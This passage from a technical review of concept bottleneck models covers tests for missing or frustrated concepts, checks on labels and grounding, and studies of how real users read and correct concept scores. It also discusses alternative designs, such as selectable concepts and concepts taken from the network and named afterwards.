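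A completeness check can show that something is missing without showing what. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a test for a missing concept based on its effects on the known ones. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth gets closer to both poles at once, and the traveller can't make sense of this without a concept of depth.

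The correlations between the three quantities show the pattern. The two distances are negatively correlated with each other, and each is negatively correlated with depth. Two things that both vary against depth ought to vary together, yet these two vary against each other. Parisini and colleagues call the known concepts *r* and *l* frustrated by a feature *j* if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj),

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two concepts and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the feature. If Z_rl is −0.4 and the other two are −0.6 and −0.5, their product is +0.3, so the signs differ and the pair is frustrated with a strength of 0.3. If one of the two were +0.5 instead, the product would be −0.3 and there would be no frustration.

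To apply the test, the builder needs candidates for *j*. Parisini and colleagues get them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features without using labels. Each concept and each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity. The test compares two directions only by how they affect the output of an unrestricted classifier, and it gives the most weight to cases where that classifier is least certain. For each pair of concepts, the test reports the feature that most frustrates the pair.

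Task-weighted frustration was higher in 50 simulations of a round Earth than in 50 of a flat one (p = 0.005), but an unweighted version of the measure did not differ reliably between them (p = 0.12). In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of CBMs and made their concept scores worse. An unrestricted model did equally well whether the hidden concept opposed the known ones or reinforced them, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

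A formula for their simplified setting shows why accuracy falls. For a yes-or-no answer that depends on a weighted sum of the concepts, the best accuracy possible from the known concepts is

1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(A / B),

where *A* is the strength of the signal available through the known concepts and *B* is the strength of everything they can't reveal. When *A* equals *B*, this comes to 75%. Part of *A* comes from the hidden concept, through its correlation with the known ones. Frustration can make this part work against the signal from the known concepts, so that *A* shrinks while *B* stays the same.

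The evidence from real data is more limited. Parisini and colleagues trained one CBM on two known concepts and another on those two plus a hidden third, for each of two tasks. The first task was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Its known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which are negatively correlated, and the hidden one was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. The second task was telling gulls from terns. Its known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was lower in the model trained on all three.

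Both comparisons gave p = 0.0488. With ten pairs of results, this is the largest possible p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05; the next is 0.064. The ten results are also not independent, because their training sets largely overlap. Most importantly, the researchers chose the third concept because they knew that it was frustrating. They showed that the measure responds to a concept they had removed, but not that it can help a builder find one that nobody has thought of.

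A frustrated pair isn't a logical contradiction either. Three quantities can all be negatively correlated, as long as the correlations are not too strong (if all three are equal, they can't be below −0.5). The pattern may also come from chance in training. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, found that the relations between concepts inside CEMs changed from one training run to the next. Even when each digit in an image always had the same colour, the CEMs failed to match 13% of the concepts with their partners. A builder should therefore repeat the frustration test over several training runs and treat any feature that recurs as a hint about what to ask experts.

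### Telling a faulty score from a different understanding

None of these failures involves disagreement between people, but they can look the same as disagreement in a log of user corrections. If users keep changing "long beak" from yes to no, they may be judging beak length relative to the body, while the labellers judged it relative to the head. Or users and labellers may agree about which beaks are long, but the concept score may depend on the shape of the head.

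A missing concept can also produce misleading corrections. A radiologist who sees a cyst but finds no score for it may raise the bone spur score to increase the predicted severity. Someone reading the log could then conclude that she and the labellers disagree about bone spurs.

If some users in the log regularly overrule a score that others accept on the same images, the two groups probably understand the concept differently. If all users overrule it, either the score is faulty or they understand the concept differently from the labellers. To find out which, the builder can have users and labellers judge the same images without seeing the scores, and then run two further tests.

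| Cause | Users and labellers, judging without the scores | Covering the beak | Corrections with the labellers' own judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users understand the concept differently | Disagree | Lowers the score | Improve the answers |
| The score depends on other evidence | Agree | Hardly changes the score | May make the answers worse |
| A concept is missing | Agree | Lowers the score | Improve the answers, but many stay wrong |

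The causes have different remedies. New labels from the users would help in the first case. In the second, a model trained on those labels could still rely on heads. In the third, the radiologist would still have no score for cysts. Several causes can occur together, so a builder who finds one should still run the remaining tests.

### The checks in order

Saralajew and colleagues recommend that builders report probe results, the accuracy achievable from people's marks, and localisation or covering tests alongside task accuracy. They set no passing thresholds, so the rules below compare each result with a control or with what the application requires. The checks that take the least effort come first, and the later ones reuse their data.

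1. **Labels.** Have people mark what a few hundred images actually show, without telling them the class, and compare their marks with the training labels. Stop if the model matches the training labels much more often than the marks do, as on CUB with 95% against 82%, unless a second look at the images shows that the people were wrong. Otherwise the model is probably inferring concepts from the class, and it needs labels made image by image.

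2. **Completeness.** Train a simple classifier to predict the answer from people's marks alone, which takes more marked images if there are many classes. Stop if its accuracy is too low for the application and the design has no declared side channel. Frustrated pairs can suggest which concept to add, but a high frustration score is no reason to stop on its own.

3. **Probe.** Predict the answer from the frozen concept scores. Stop if the model is more accurate than the probe by more than the usual variation between training runs, and the builder can't say which channel the difference comes through. If the scores support much higher accuracy than people's marks do, the next check becomes the decisive one.

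4. **Grounding.** Cover the part of the image that each concept refers to, then an unrelated part of the same size. Stop if a concept that users will rely on responds no more to its own part than to the other, and retrain the model or remove the concept. For a concept without a location, such as size, use pairs of images that differ in that property and as little else as possible.

5. **Corrections.** Replace the scores with people's marks, one concept at a time and then several together. Stop if the answers get worse as the number of correct values grows. The two-species model would fail here at the first correction, after passing every test of accuracy.

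## Testing whether users read and correct the concepts as intended

A model can pass every check on its concept scores and still mislead its users, because they may understand the concept names differently from the people who labelled the data. Most published tests of interventions can't detect this because they don't involve users. Researchers replace the model's scores with the dataset's own labels and report the rise in accuracy as the benefit of human correction, which assumes that users would give the same answers as the labellers.

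### Corrections without a user

Papers in 2026 still use labels to simulate users' corrections. Shi and colleagues raised the score of every concept that the bird labels list as present, which increased species accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The changes also made 10% of the previously correct predictions wrong, even though every change followed the labels. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies images from written captions and tests "human intervention" by adding the top concept of the image's true class to the caption. This raises accuracy on the 20 most confused classes by 12 to 14 points, but a user who knew which concept to add would already know the class. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the simulated user suppresses concepts that contributed to a wrong answer and that the labels list as absent. These tests show that changing the concepts changes the model's answer,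 but not whether real users would make the same changes.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, call it unrealistic to assume that users never make mistakes. Their model learns when to defer to a person on a concept and when to use its own prediction. But they too used simulated people, who were right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time on artificial data. For the bird data, they generated random answers from the original workers' certainty ratings.

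A user who understands a concept differently from the labellers makes systematic mistakes. For example, a user who judges a beak's size relative to the body will disagree with the labels on the same birds every time. A deferring model trained on that user's answers would learn to stop requesting them for beaks. This would protect the model's accuracy, but nobody would find out that the user and the labellers meant different things.

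### One bird, two answers

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one word. Suppose a model decides between two species by computing

z = 3 · (long beak) + 1 · (striped) − 2,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the probability of the first species is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The bird in the photograph is striped. If the user marks the beak as long, z is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If not, z is −1 and the probability is 0.27. A user who measures the beak against the head and another who measures it against the body can therefore get opposite answers from the same image, although both looked carefully and both are right by their own standard.

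A disagreement does more damage when the concept has a larger weight. If the two users disagreed about "striped" instead, the probability would be 0.88 or 0.73 for a long beak, and 0.27 or 0.12 for a short one. In each case, the model would name the same species for both users. A team with little time should therefore test the concepts with the largest weights first.

Now suppose that the model's users check 100 photographs of striped birds. The right answer is the first species whenever the beak is long relative to the head, which is the labellers' standard. The model misclassifies the beak in 15 photographs, so its accuracy is 85%.

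| Who corrects every beak | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 85% |
| The dataset's labels, or users who measure against the head | 100% |
| Users who measure against the body and differ from the labels on 20 birds | 80% |
| Half the users of each kind, on average | 90% |

A simulated test would show a gain of 15 points. Even a trial with real users would show an average gain of 5 points, although half of the users made the model worse. This is visible only if each user's results are kept separate.

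*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that the more strongly a model's answer depends on its concept values, the more right corrections help and wrong ones harm. Work to reduce leakage therefore makes it more important that users and labellers agree. Errors in the training labels also make corrections less useful. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy once every concept was correct. A model trained with 40% label noise was less accurate, even after every concept was corrected, than a clean-label model with no corrections. Even slight mistakes by the corrector caused a further marked drop in accuracy.

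### Letting people express their uncertainty

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, used real people's judgments as corrections and let those people say how sure they were. They began with artificial data, where they could control the uncertainty. Each example contained ten images of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the task was to count the ones. To make an image uncertain, they blended the two digits and gave it a label between 0 and 1. Models trained on definite labels gained much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, even when the degree of uncertainty differed from the user's, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

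Collins and colleagues then turned to the certainty ratings in the original bird data. A worker who rated a bird's beak as "probably" dagger-shaped might have been 60% or 90% sure, and the number the researchers chose sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The rating also doesn't show where the remaining doubt lies. If the worker was 70% sure of a dagger shape, the other 30% might belong to "pointed" alone or be spread across all the other shapes on the list. Corrections worked much less well when the researchers assumed the doubt was spread across all of them.

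To avoid such guesswork, Collins and colleagues built UElic, an elicitation tool that shows a photograph and one group of attributes, such as the possible wing colours. The participant selects the plausible ones and drags a bar for each to show how probable it is. They recruited 89 people online, and each judged all 28 groups of attributes for two birds, which gives 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 soft annotations. About half the photographs were ones that several trained models had got wrong, so the set is harder than an ordinary set of bird photographs.

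When the researchers entered these answers as corrections, some turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and others did the reverse. This happened even when the program choosing the next concept to correct already had the true species and the person's answer. No real system could choose as well, so a better order of questions would not have removed the problem. Training on uncertain labels from the original bird data reduced the losses in accuracy but didn't eliminate them.

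The remedy was only partial, perhaps partly because the training labels were averages over each species. Collins and colleagues found that corrections also worked markedly better with such averages than with individual workers' answers. But a species average helps identify the bird even when the relevant part is hidden, and a user looking at one photograph can't supply that information.

Participants also differed in calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities matched the facts. Most did reasonably well, but a few did very poorly. As a group, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, perhaps because it was easier to choose one or two attributes and drag the bar to 100. Many answers were exactly 50, the tool's default. However, Collins and colleagues used the original workers' species averages as the facts, which they acknowledge are not definitive. Someone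 who is sure that a belly is rufous therefore counts as overconfident if most of the original workers called it red, even if that person simply understands the colour differently.

People also gave substantial probability to attributes outside the usual list of 112, and a standard CBM has no scores for those attributes that people could correct. In the digit task, corrections lowered a CBM's accuracy when half the concepts were removed, and uncertain corrections lowered it further.

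These participants labelled photographs without seeing a model's scores, and the researchers applied the answers afterwards. The experiment therefore shows how people's judgments affect a model, but not which scores people would notice and change.

### What people do with the controls

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people change a model's concept values themselves. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that displayed 22 clinical findings, which they could adjust with sliders. Seven of them used the sliders, making 93 changes in all. The changes often made the findings more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for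 those who didn't. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighs concepts differently from people. Measuring agreement on labels can't detect this difference, because a dermatologist can agree completely with the labellers about what "scale" looks like and still expect it to count for more in the diagnosis than it does in the model.

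Their second experiment, with 104 blackjack players, helps to separate that problem from differences in meaning, because concepts such as the total of a hand have exact definitions. Correcting an inaccurate model improved its suggested moves or left them equally good, while changing an accurate model tended to make them worse. Many of the players' 243 changes were probably not corrections. The researchers classed 160 as exploratory because the player set an intermediate value or altered the same concept repeatedly. A builder who treats every slider movement as a claim about the input would therefore misinterpret most of the changes.

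Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger trials. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items with one of four kinds of support. The models showed six concepts, and the researchers chose items so that the model was right on eight of every ten.

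| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the model | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concept values that users changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that users changed | 9% | 5% |

People who could change the concepts did better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, and the difference was just significant. The people who used the controls may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation is unlikely to explain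 everything, since leaving out people who never changed a concept made no difference for emails.

Users were more likely to change a wrong value than a right one, as intended, but right values usually outnumber wrong ones. If one value in ten were wrong, the rates in the table imply that 79% of the changes to emails and 58% of those to sparrows would overwrite a value that matched the labels. Some of these changes would be experiments or slips, and others would come from people who understood the concept differently, but we can't tell these apart from the counts alone.

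The email concepts were open to interpretation. When two of the researchers labelled the items using the definitions given to participants, they agreed on 90% of the bird judgments but only 74% of the email judgments (chance agreement would be 50%). This may be why answers were more accurate on bird items with corrections (88%) than on those without (79%), while accuracy on email items was about the same (82% with corrections and 83% without). The tasks also differed in familiarity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of clear concepts.

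The email study had another source of confusion. To make the names easier to understand, Bogani and colleagues displayed the dataset's feature "curiosity" as "update notification" and told participants that it meant news about activities or interests within an established service or relationship, but the model had learned the concept from labels for curiosity. An advertisement can arouse curiosity without containing such news, and a user who then switches "update notification" off follows the instructions but contradicts the training data. Renaming a concept to prevent misunderstanding can therefore create a mismatch between users' corrections and the training labels, unless someone relabels the examples under the new name.

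In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. Ordinary users, working with typical photographs and species-level labels, would have more trouble.

### How many concepts a person can check

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested lists of more than six concepts with 125 online workers. Most of them received 8, 16 or 32 concepts with each photograph of a scene, marked which were present, and guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

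| Concepts shown | Present concepts that people marked | Median time per image | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| None, example images instead | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The workers missed more than a quarter of the concepts even in the shortest list. As the list grew, the time they spent on each concept fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4. At the faster pace, checking all 112 bird attributes would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. When the workers could choose, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The dataset lists the missed concepts as present, so a few of the misses may reflect a different understanding of the word.

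Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that models often learn a class more easily than the concepts meant to explain it. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the true cases above the others, and adjusted it to make rare and common categories comparable. On the bird data, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. In a collection of scenes, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than the concepts "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) and "bathtub" (11.1%).

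The 2.3% looks worse than it is because the adjustment assumes each concept appears in only one photograph in 200. At that rate, a detector that finds 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would have a precision of about 4%. The gap between concepts and species is still large. A model that recognises a bathroom more easily than a bathtub can use the room to predict the bathtub, much as the audited bird model used the head to predict the wing.

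Users' own traits matter too. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, asked users of four automated modelling tools whether they could make sense of the output. People who scored higher on tests of numeracy and of the tendency to override a tempting wrong answer found the output easier to interpret, but their scores didn't predict whether they felt able to explain how the tool had produced it. Only 38 people were in this analysis, the tools were not CBMs, and the ratings record what people thought they understood. Still, the result is a reason to test a model meant for nurses on nurses rather than on data scientists.

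### A test with the intended users

The following procedure tests whether a model's intended users understand and correct its concepts as its builders expect. Asking users whether the concept names are clear is not enough, because people tend to assume that others share their understanding.

1. Recruit people from every group that will use the model, and choose about 100 inputs that played no part in training. Include many borderline cases, but keep a random sample of ordinary inputs among them so that the team can estimate everyday accuracy. Show the names and definitions exactly as the finished interface will show them.

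2. Have each person label the concepts on every input without seeing the model's scores, its answer or the true class. Offer "can't tell" as an option. With six concepts, this takes 600 judgments, or 14 to 22 minutes at the pace of Ramaswamy and colleagues' workers, and longer if many cases are hard.

3. Compare each person's answers with the training labels, one concept at a time. Record the direction of the mismatches, since a person who says "long" too often needs different help from one who says it too rarely. If the training labels describe whole classes, relabel these inputs one by one first. Otherwise a bird with a hidden belly will count as a disagreement.

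4. Ask the same people again a few weeks later, with the inputs in a new order. The rate at which they repeat their answers shows how much agreement with the labels to expect.

5. Enter each person's answers into the model separately. Compare its accuracy with no corrections, with the dataset's labels and with that person's answers, and count the people whose corrections lower it. As in *Measuring What Matters*, also limit the number of corrections, because few users will check every concept.

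6. Let the users work with the live model. Record which wrong scores they change, which they overlook and which right ones they overwrite. Give them one control for trying out values and another for submitting a final judgment.

The fourth step needs a little arithmetic. Suppose a person slips on a share *e* of the inputs, independently each time. The chance *R* of giving the same answer twice is (1 − e)² + e², so

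e = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2.

A person who repeats 90% of her answers when asked again slips about 5% of the time. If she understood the concept as the labellers did, she would match about 95% of their labels if the labels had no errors, and 90% if they had as many slips as her own answers. If she matches only 75%, the shortfall of 15 to 20 points probably comes from a difference in meaning. These estimates are only a guide, because slips are more common on borderline inputs. Chance also makes an agreement rate of 80% on 100 inputs uncertain by about eight points either way.

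### Reading the results and repairing the fault

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Users repeat their answers but depart from the labels in one direction | They apply another standard | A definition with a measurable cutoff, or new labels |
| Groups of users each repeat their answers but contradict one another | Several variants of the concept | A definition plus training, or two separate concepts |
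| Users contradict their own earlier answers | The input or the question is unclear | Example images, a better view, "can't tell" |
| Users match the labels, but their corrections don't help | The scores, the weights or the concept set | The checks on the model itself |
| Users match the labels but leave wrong scores unchanged | They don't check, or can't check so many | A shorter list, with the most heavily weighted concepts first |

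Users can apply a definition with a cutoff, such as "longer than the head", without making a judgment call. But the email definition of time pressure covered immediacy, deadlines and the need for rapid action, so users have to decide whether "please reply by Friday" qualifies. If the builder changes a definition, the old training labels may no longer fit it, so someone has to check a sample of them too.

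Example images can clarify cases that a definition leaves open. The most useful examples fall just on either side of the boundary, such as a beak barely long enough to count as long and one slightly too short, because people already agree that herons have long beaks and sparrows don't. If the examples differ only in the beak, users are less likely to draw the wrong conclusion, such as that birds with long beaks live near water.

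Training goes further by letting users label practice images, see the labellers' answers and read the reason for each difference. Collins and colleagues propose a programme to teach people calibration, and the same format could teach what a concept means. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues compared trained users with untrained ones, so a team should measure the effect of training for itself. It can train half the users, test everyone on new images, and test them again a month later to see whether the trained users have returned to their old standard.

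Where the profession has a standard, the labellers may not have followed it. If radiologists consistently disagree with the labels about bone spurs, and an expert panel sides with the radiologists, the team should relabel the x-rays and retrain the model instead of teaching users the model's mistakes.

Training is practical for a hospital department whose members will use the model every day, but someone who uses a bird-identification app once won't work through practice images and may never open a page of definitions. Labels for such users have to contain the definition, so "beak longer than head" is a better label than "long beak".

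## Choosing a design when one concept set does not fit everyone

A name that contains its definition, such as "beak longer than head", helps users who are willing to adopt the labellers' standard. Some users have good reasons to keep their own standard, and others need a concept that the set doesn't contain. Builders have four alternatives to an unexplained fixed set: keep the set and teach it, let people have or choose their own concepts, select a short list from a large pool, or take concepts from a trained network and name them afterwards.

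These designs solve different problems. Suppose 60% of users agree with every "long beak" label, and the other 40% disagree with the labels on 20% of the photographs. Users then disagree with an average of 0.4 × 20% = 8% of the labels. The table shows how each design could address this disagreement.

| Change | Average disagreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Training removes half of the minority's differences | 4% |
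| Each group gets its own labels, but one user in ten is in the wrong group | 2% |
| The minority switches the concept off | 0%, but they lose the concept |
| A shorter list that still contains the concept | 8% |
| A concept from the network whose name divides users in the same way | 8% |

Only teaching and personal concepts reduce users' disagreement about the names. The other two designs can fill gaps in a concept set or shorten it, which is useful if users agree about the names but the set is incomplete or too long.

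### Keeping one set and teaching it

Professions keep a shared vocabulary by changing how their members judge cases. The knee radiologists, for example, had both a written grading scale and a procedure for settling disagreements. A model builder who wants the same result needs a glossary, practice cases, and someone with the authority to settle disputes.

The evidence for this design is indirect because the trials of CBMs with real users didn't compare trained people with untrained ones. The time required is easier to estimate. Training 50 radiologists for an hour each takes 50 hours, and new staff need the training too. In return, scores stay comparable from year to year.

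Teaching users the concept set also requires a reason why they should be the ones to change. In radiology, a medical standard can provide that reason, but nobody has comparable authority to say which streets feel welcoming. Teaching also doesn't add concepts that the set lacks.

### Letting users choose their concepts

Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, built a CBM that lets users choose which concepts it uses, without retraining. Setting the unwanted scores to zero would not be enough, because zero can also mean that a concept is absent. Barker and colleagues therefore give the answer predictor a second list, the mask, which has a 1 for each selected concept and a 0 for each of the others. With three concepts and the second switched off, the predictor receives

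(c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1).

During training, the program repeatedly picks a random number of concepts and then a random selection of that size, so the predictor learns to work with any selection. If the user has no preference, the program can choose the concepts. The more accurate of two versions starts with all the concepts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the model least uncertain about the answer.

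The bird experiment combined the 112 attributes into 28 broader concepts, such as "wing colour". The model identified 76.1% of species correctly with six concepts per photograph, compared with 75.3% with all 28. But the program needs all 28 scores to choose the six for each photograph, so the 22 concepts that the user doesn't see also influence the explanation. The concept labels also came from the species vote, which makes a few concepts unusually informative about the species.

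Barker and colleagues showed 30 online workers 30 bird photographs each and asked which concepts were relevant to identifying the species. When several people judged the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average. This is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that people have individual preferences, because random choices could differ by about as much. If the figure counts the concepts that only one of two people selected, two people who each picked six of the 28 concepts at random would differ by 2 × 6 × 22/28 = 9.4 on average. Six is a plausible number, since most of the selections printed as examples contain between three and nine concepts. The study also doesn't report anyone choosing again for the same photograph, so lasting preferences can't be separated from indecision.

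Overall, however, people often picked "shape" and "bill length" and rarely picked "nape colour" or "under tail colour". Some said they struggled to understand the harder concepts. The model was less accurate with people's selections than with random selections of the same size. The participants were not necessarily bird experts, and the test measured which concepts help the model, not which would help a person. Even so, a builder can't assume that users will choose an informative set.

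Selecting concepts changes which concepts count towards the answer, but not what they mean. Two users who both select "bill length" can still disagree about which bills are long. Selection suits people who give different weights to the same properties, as Ana and Ben did with the penguin. It also lets a user switch off a concept whose labels she rejects, but the model then loses whatever that concept contributed.

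Switching a concept off doesn't remove everything related to it. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a user could exclude "male" while the model still used "no beard" and "5 o'clock shadow". Barker and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts can preserve a bias. In their simulation, each correction had a larger effect when the concept set was smaller, and the same would apply to wrong corrections.

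When people disagree about what a concept means, they need separate predictors for each group or person, which require more labels. Later selective designs mostly change the number of concepts rather than their meanings. For example, Matryoshka CBM (2026) orders a given vocabulary so that one model can work with several fixed numbers of concepts.

### Selecting a short list from a large pool

*AnyBottle* starts with thousands of unnamed features. They come from a sparse autoencoder, like the candidate features in the test for concept frustration. The bottleneck is meant to reproduce the answers of an unrestricted classifier, called the teacher.

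The program selects features in rounds. In each round, it finds the inputs on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, then looks for parts of those inputs that affect the teacher's answer but not the bottleneck's. It then adds whichever feature active in those parts best accounts for the remaining difference. On ten object classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain feature that helped recognise chainsaws, and the fifteenth added a small-spheres feature that helped with golf balls.

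The program then trains the final predictor on lists cut to random lengths, always keeping the concepts it selected first, so that the predictor learns to work with only the beginning of the list. In use, the model can add concepts in order and stop once its confidence passes a threshold. It needed two concepts to identify one gorilla with 90% confidence, and 14 to identify a polar bear that was harder to classify with 95% confidence.

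On five of six image datasets, the method used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier using the same pool. Its accuracy was close to the teacher's or better. The method's way of selecting features seems to help. Choosing features at random led to an average of 231 concepts and an accuracy gap of 2.1 percentage points to the teacher, compared with 145 concepts and 0.4 points for the full method. On three datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy, but images of skin lesions required 135.

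The disagreement that guides selection is between two models, and no user takes part, so none of this deals with disagreement between people. The program also tends to select concepts that reproduce the teacher's answers, so if the teacher identifies boats by the water around them, a water feature may enter the list. The program can't select a concept that is missing from the pool.

A short list makes it more practical to check the concepts with people. At the pace of the online workers who checked concepts in photographs, one person would take between 63 and 99 minutes to test 27 names on 100 images. Checking matters because the features are named only after the program has chosen them. An automated system can propose names and test them by editing images, for instance to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. *AnyBottle* still recommends that a person check the results, and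 leaves verification of the automatic names to future work.

### Taking concepts from the model itself

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* also begins with a sparse autoencoder, but treats a feature's name as "only a hypothesis" and trains a new concept layer to match the name. GPT-4.1 names each feature from ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. The method merges nearly identical names. The new layer then learns from GPT-4.1's labels for a sample of images.

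The advantage is that the network has already learned something related to each concept from the available data. Concepts that a language model lists in advance may not appear in the images. For skin lesions, such lists included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

The table compares accuracy when about five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to each class score. This limit is useful because a model with many concepts can rebuild hidden information from them.

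| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts from the network | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Language model's concepts, labelled by an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Language model's concepts, learned without concept labels | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Taking concepts from the network gave the best bottleneck in each column, but accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. With ten or more contributing concepts on the bird data, random words did about as well as the real names. On the skin lesion data, some concepts for ordinary moles had names that referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting.

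The names also have to make sense to people who didn't produce them. Setting the skin-lesion concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero corrected one wrong diagnosis, but a user can make that correction only if she knows what such nests look like. Two dermatologists could also disagree about how many dots make a cluster. Concepts from a network can fill gaps that the builders overlooked, but users may still disagree about when those concepts apply.

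GPT-4.1 labels each batch using the concept's name and the 25 images that activate the feature most strongly. Users who see only the name have less information about the concept than the labeller did, which adds another mismatch. Showing them the same 25 images would be an easy improvement.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The human check would cost more, because judging 278 names on 100 photographs would take one person 11 to 17 hours, and the builder needs several people from each group of users. The builder could begin with the concepts that contribute most to the answers.

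### The argument for new words

All these designs describe concepts in existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that existing words are not enough for communication between people and machines, because the two have different concepts. It proposes neologisms, or new words, for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people lack.

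Their main example of a machine concept comes from Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. A new word could let players discuss such a concept without explaining it each time. The word would have to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would guard against wishful interpretation. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity followed the sentiment of a text, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests that the unit matches what people mean by sentiment. A name such as "sentiment-M", for the machine's version, would remind readers that they still have to find out where it differs from the human concept.

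As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues added a word to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the new word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The word affects the output only when someone uses it.

They tried this with three words:

- One stood for keeping to a requested length. In the test they report, the unmodified model, Gemma, never met requests for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but it often did when the prompt contained the new word.
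- Another stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- The last stood for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Asking for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Many of its lowest-rated answers were refusals, which tells people something about how Gemma rates answers.

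These experiments show that a new word can control a model. They tested only models, so they don't show that people would understand the words the same way.

### Convergence and the sufficiency of existing language

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people's and machines' concepts to widen as machines surpass people, because people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. They reply to several opposing views, including the view that these concepts will converge as models grow, since larger models already write poems and code that people find useful. They answer that tiny, meaningless changes to an input can still alter a model's output, and that people can't make sense of these failures.

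This reply is persuasive for Go and chess, where programs have found moves that people had not considered. It is less persuasive for a bird model, which could name species more accurately than people do and still have the same concept of a black wing.

Another version of the convergence view doesn't depend on scale alone. The essay *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* explains work by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who hold that the environment determines which concepts are useful for prediction. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarises nearly everything that matters about its particles. Any effective mind that observes similar surroundings should then arrive at similar concepts. The essay adds that language models' concepts may differ from ours because the models have learned mostly from human text rather than from the physical world.

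Even if everyone converged on the same useful properties, much of the disagreement between people would remain. Everyone might find the ratio of beak to head useful, but if that ratio varies smoothly from bird to bird, nothing in the environment determines where "long" begins. According to the essay, nearly all people seem to share the concept of a ball. The experiments on categories found the same kind of agreement about typical examples, but disagreement about borderline ones.

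Another opposing view is that existing language is enough, because people can combine old words into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept but say that long descriptions are cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form the word "houseboat".

This reply is weaker for a CBM. The user doesn't have to repeat a description in conversation, because the builder can print it beside the score. "Beak longer than head" is also short enough to serve as a name. New words are more useful when a concept takes a paragraph to explain and the same users will discuss it often.

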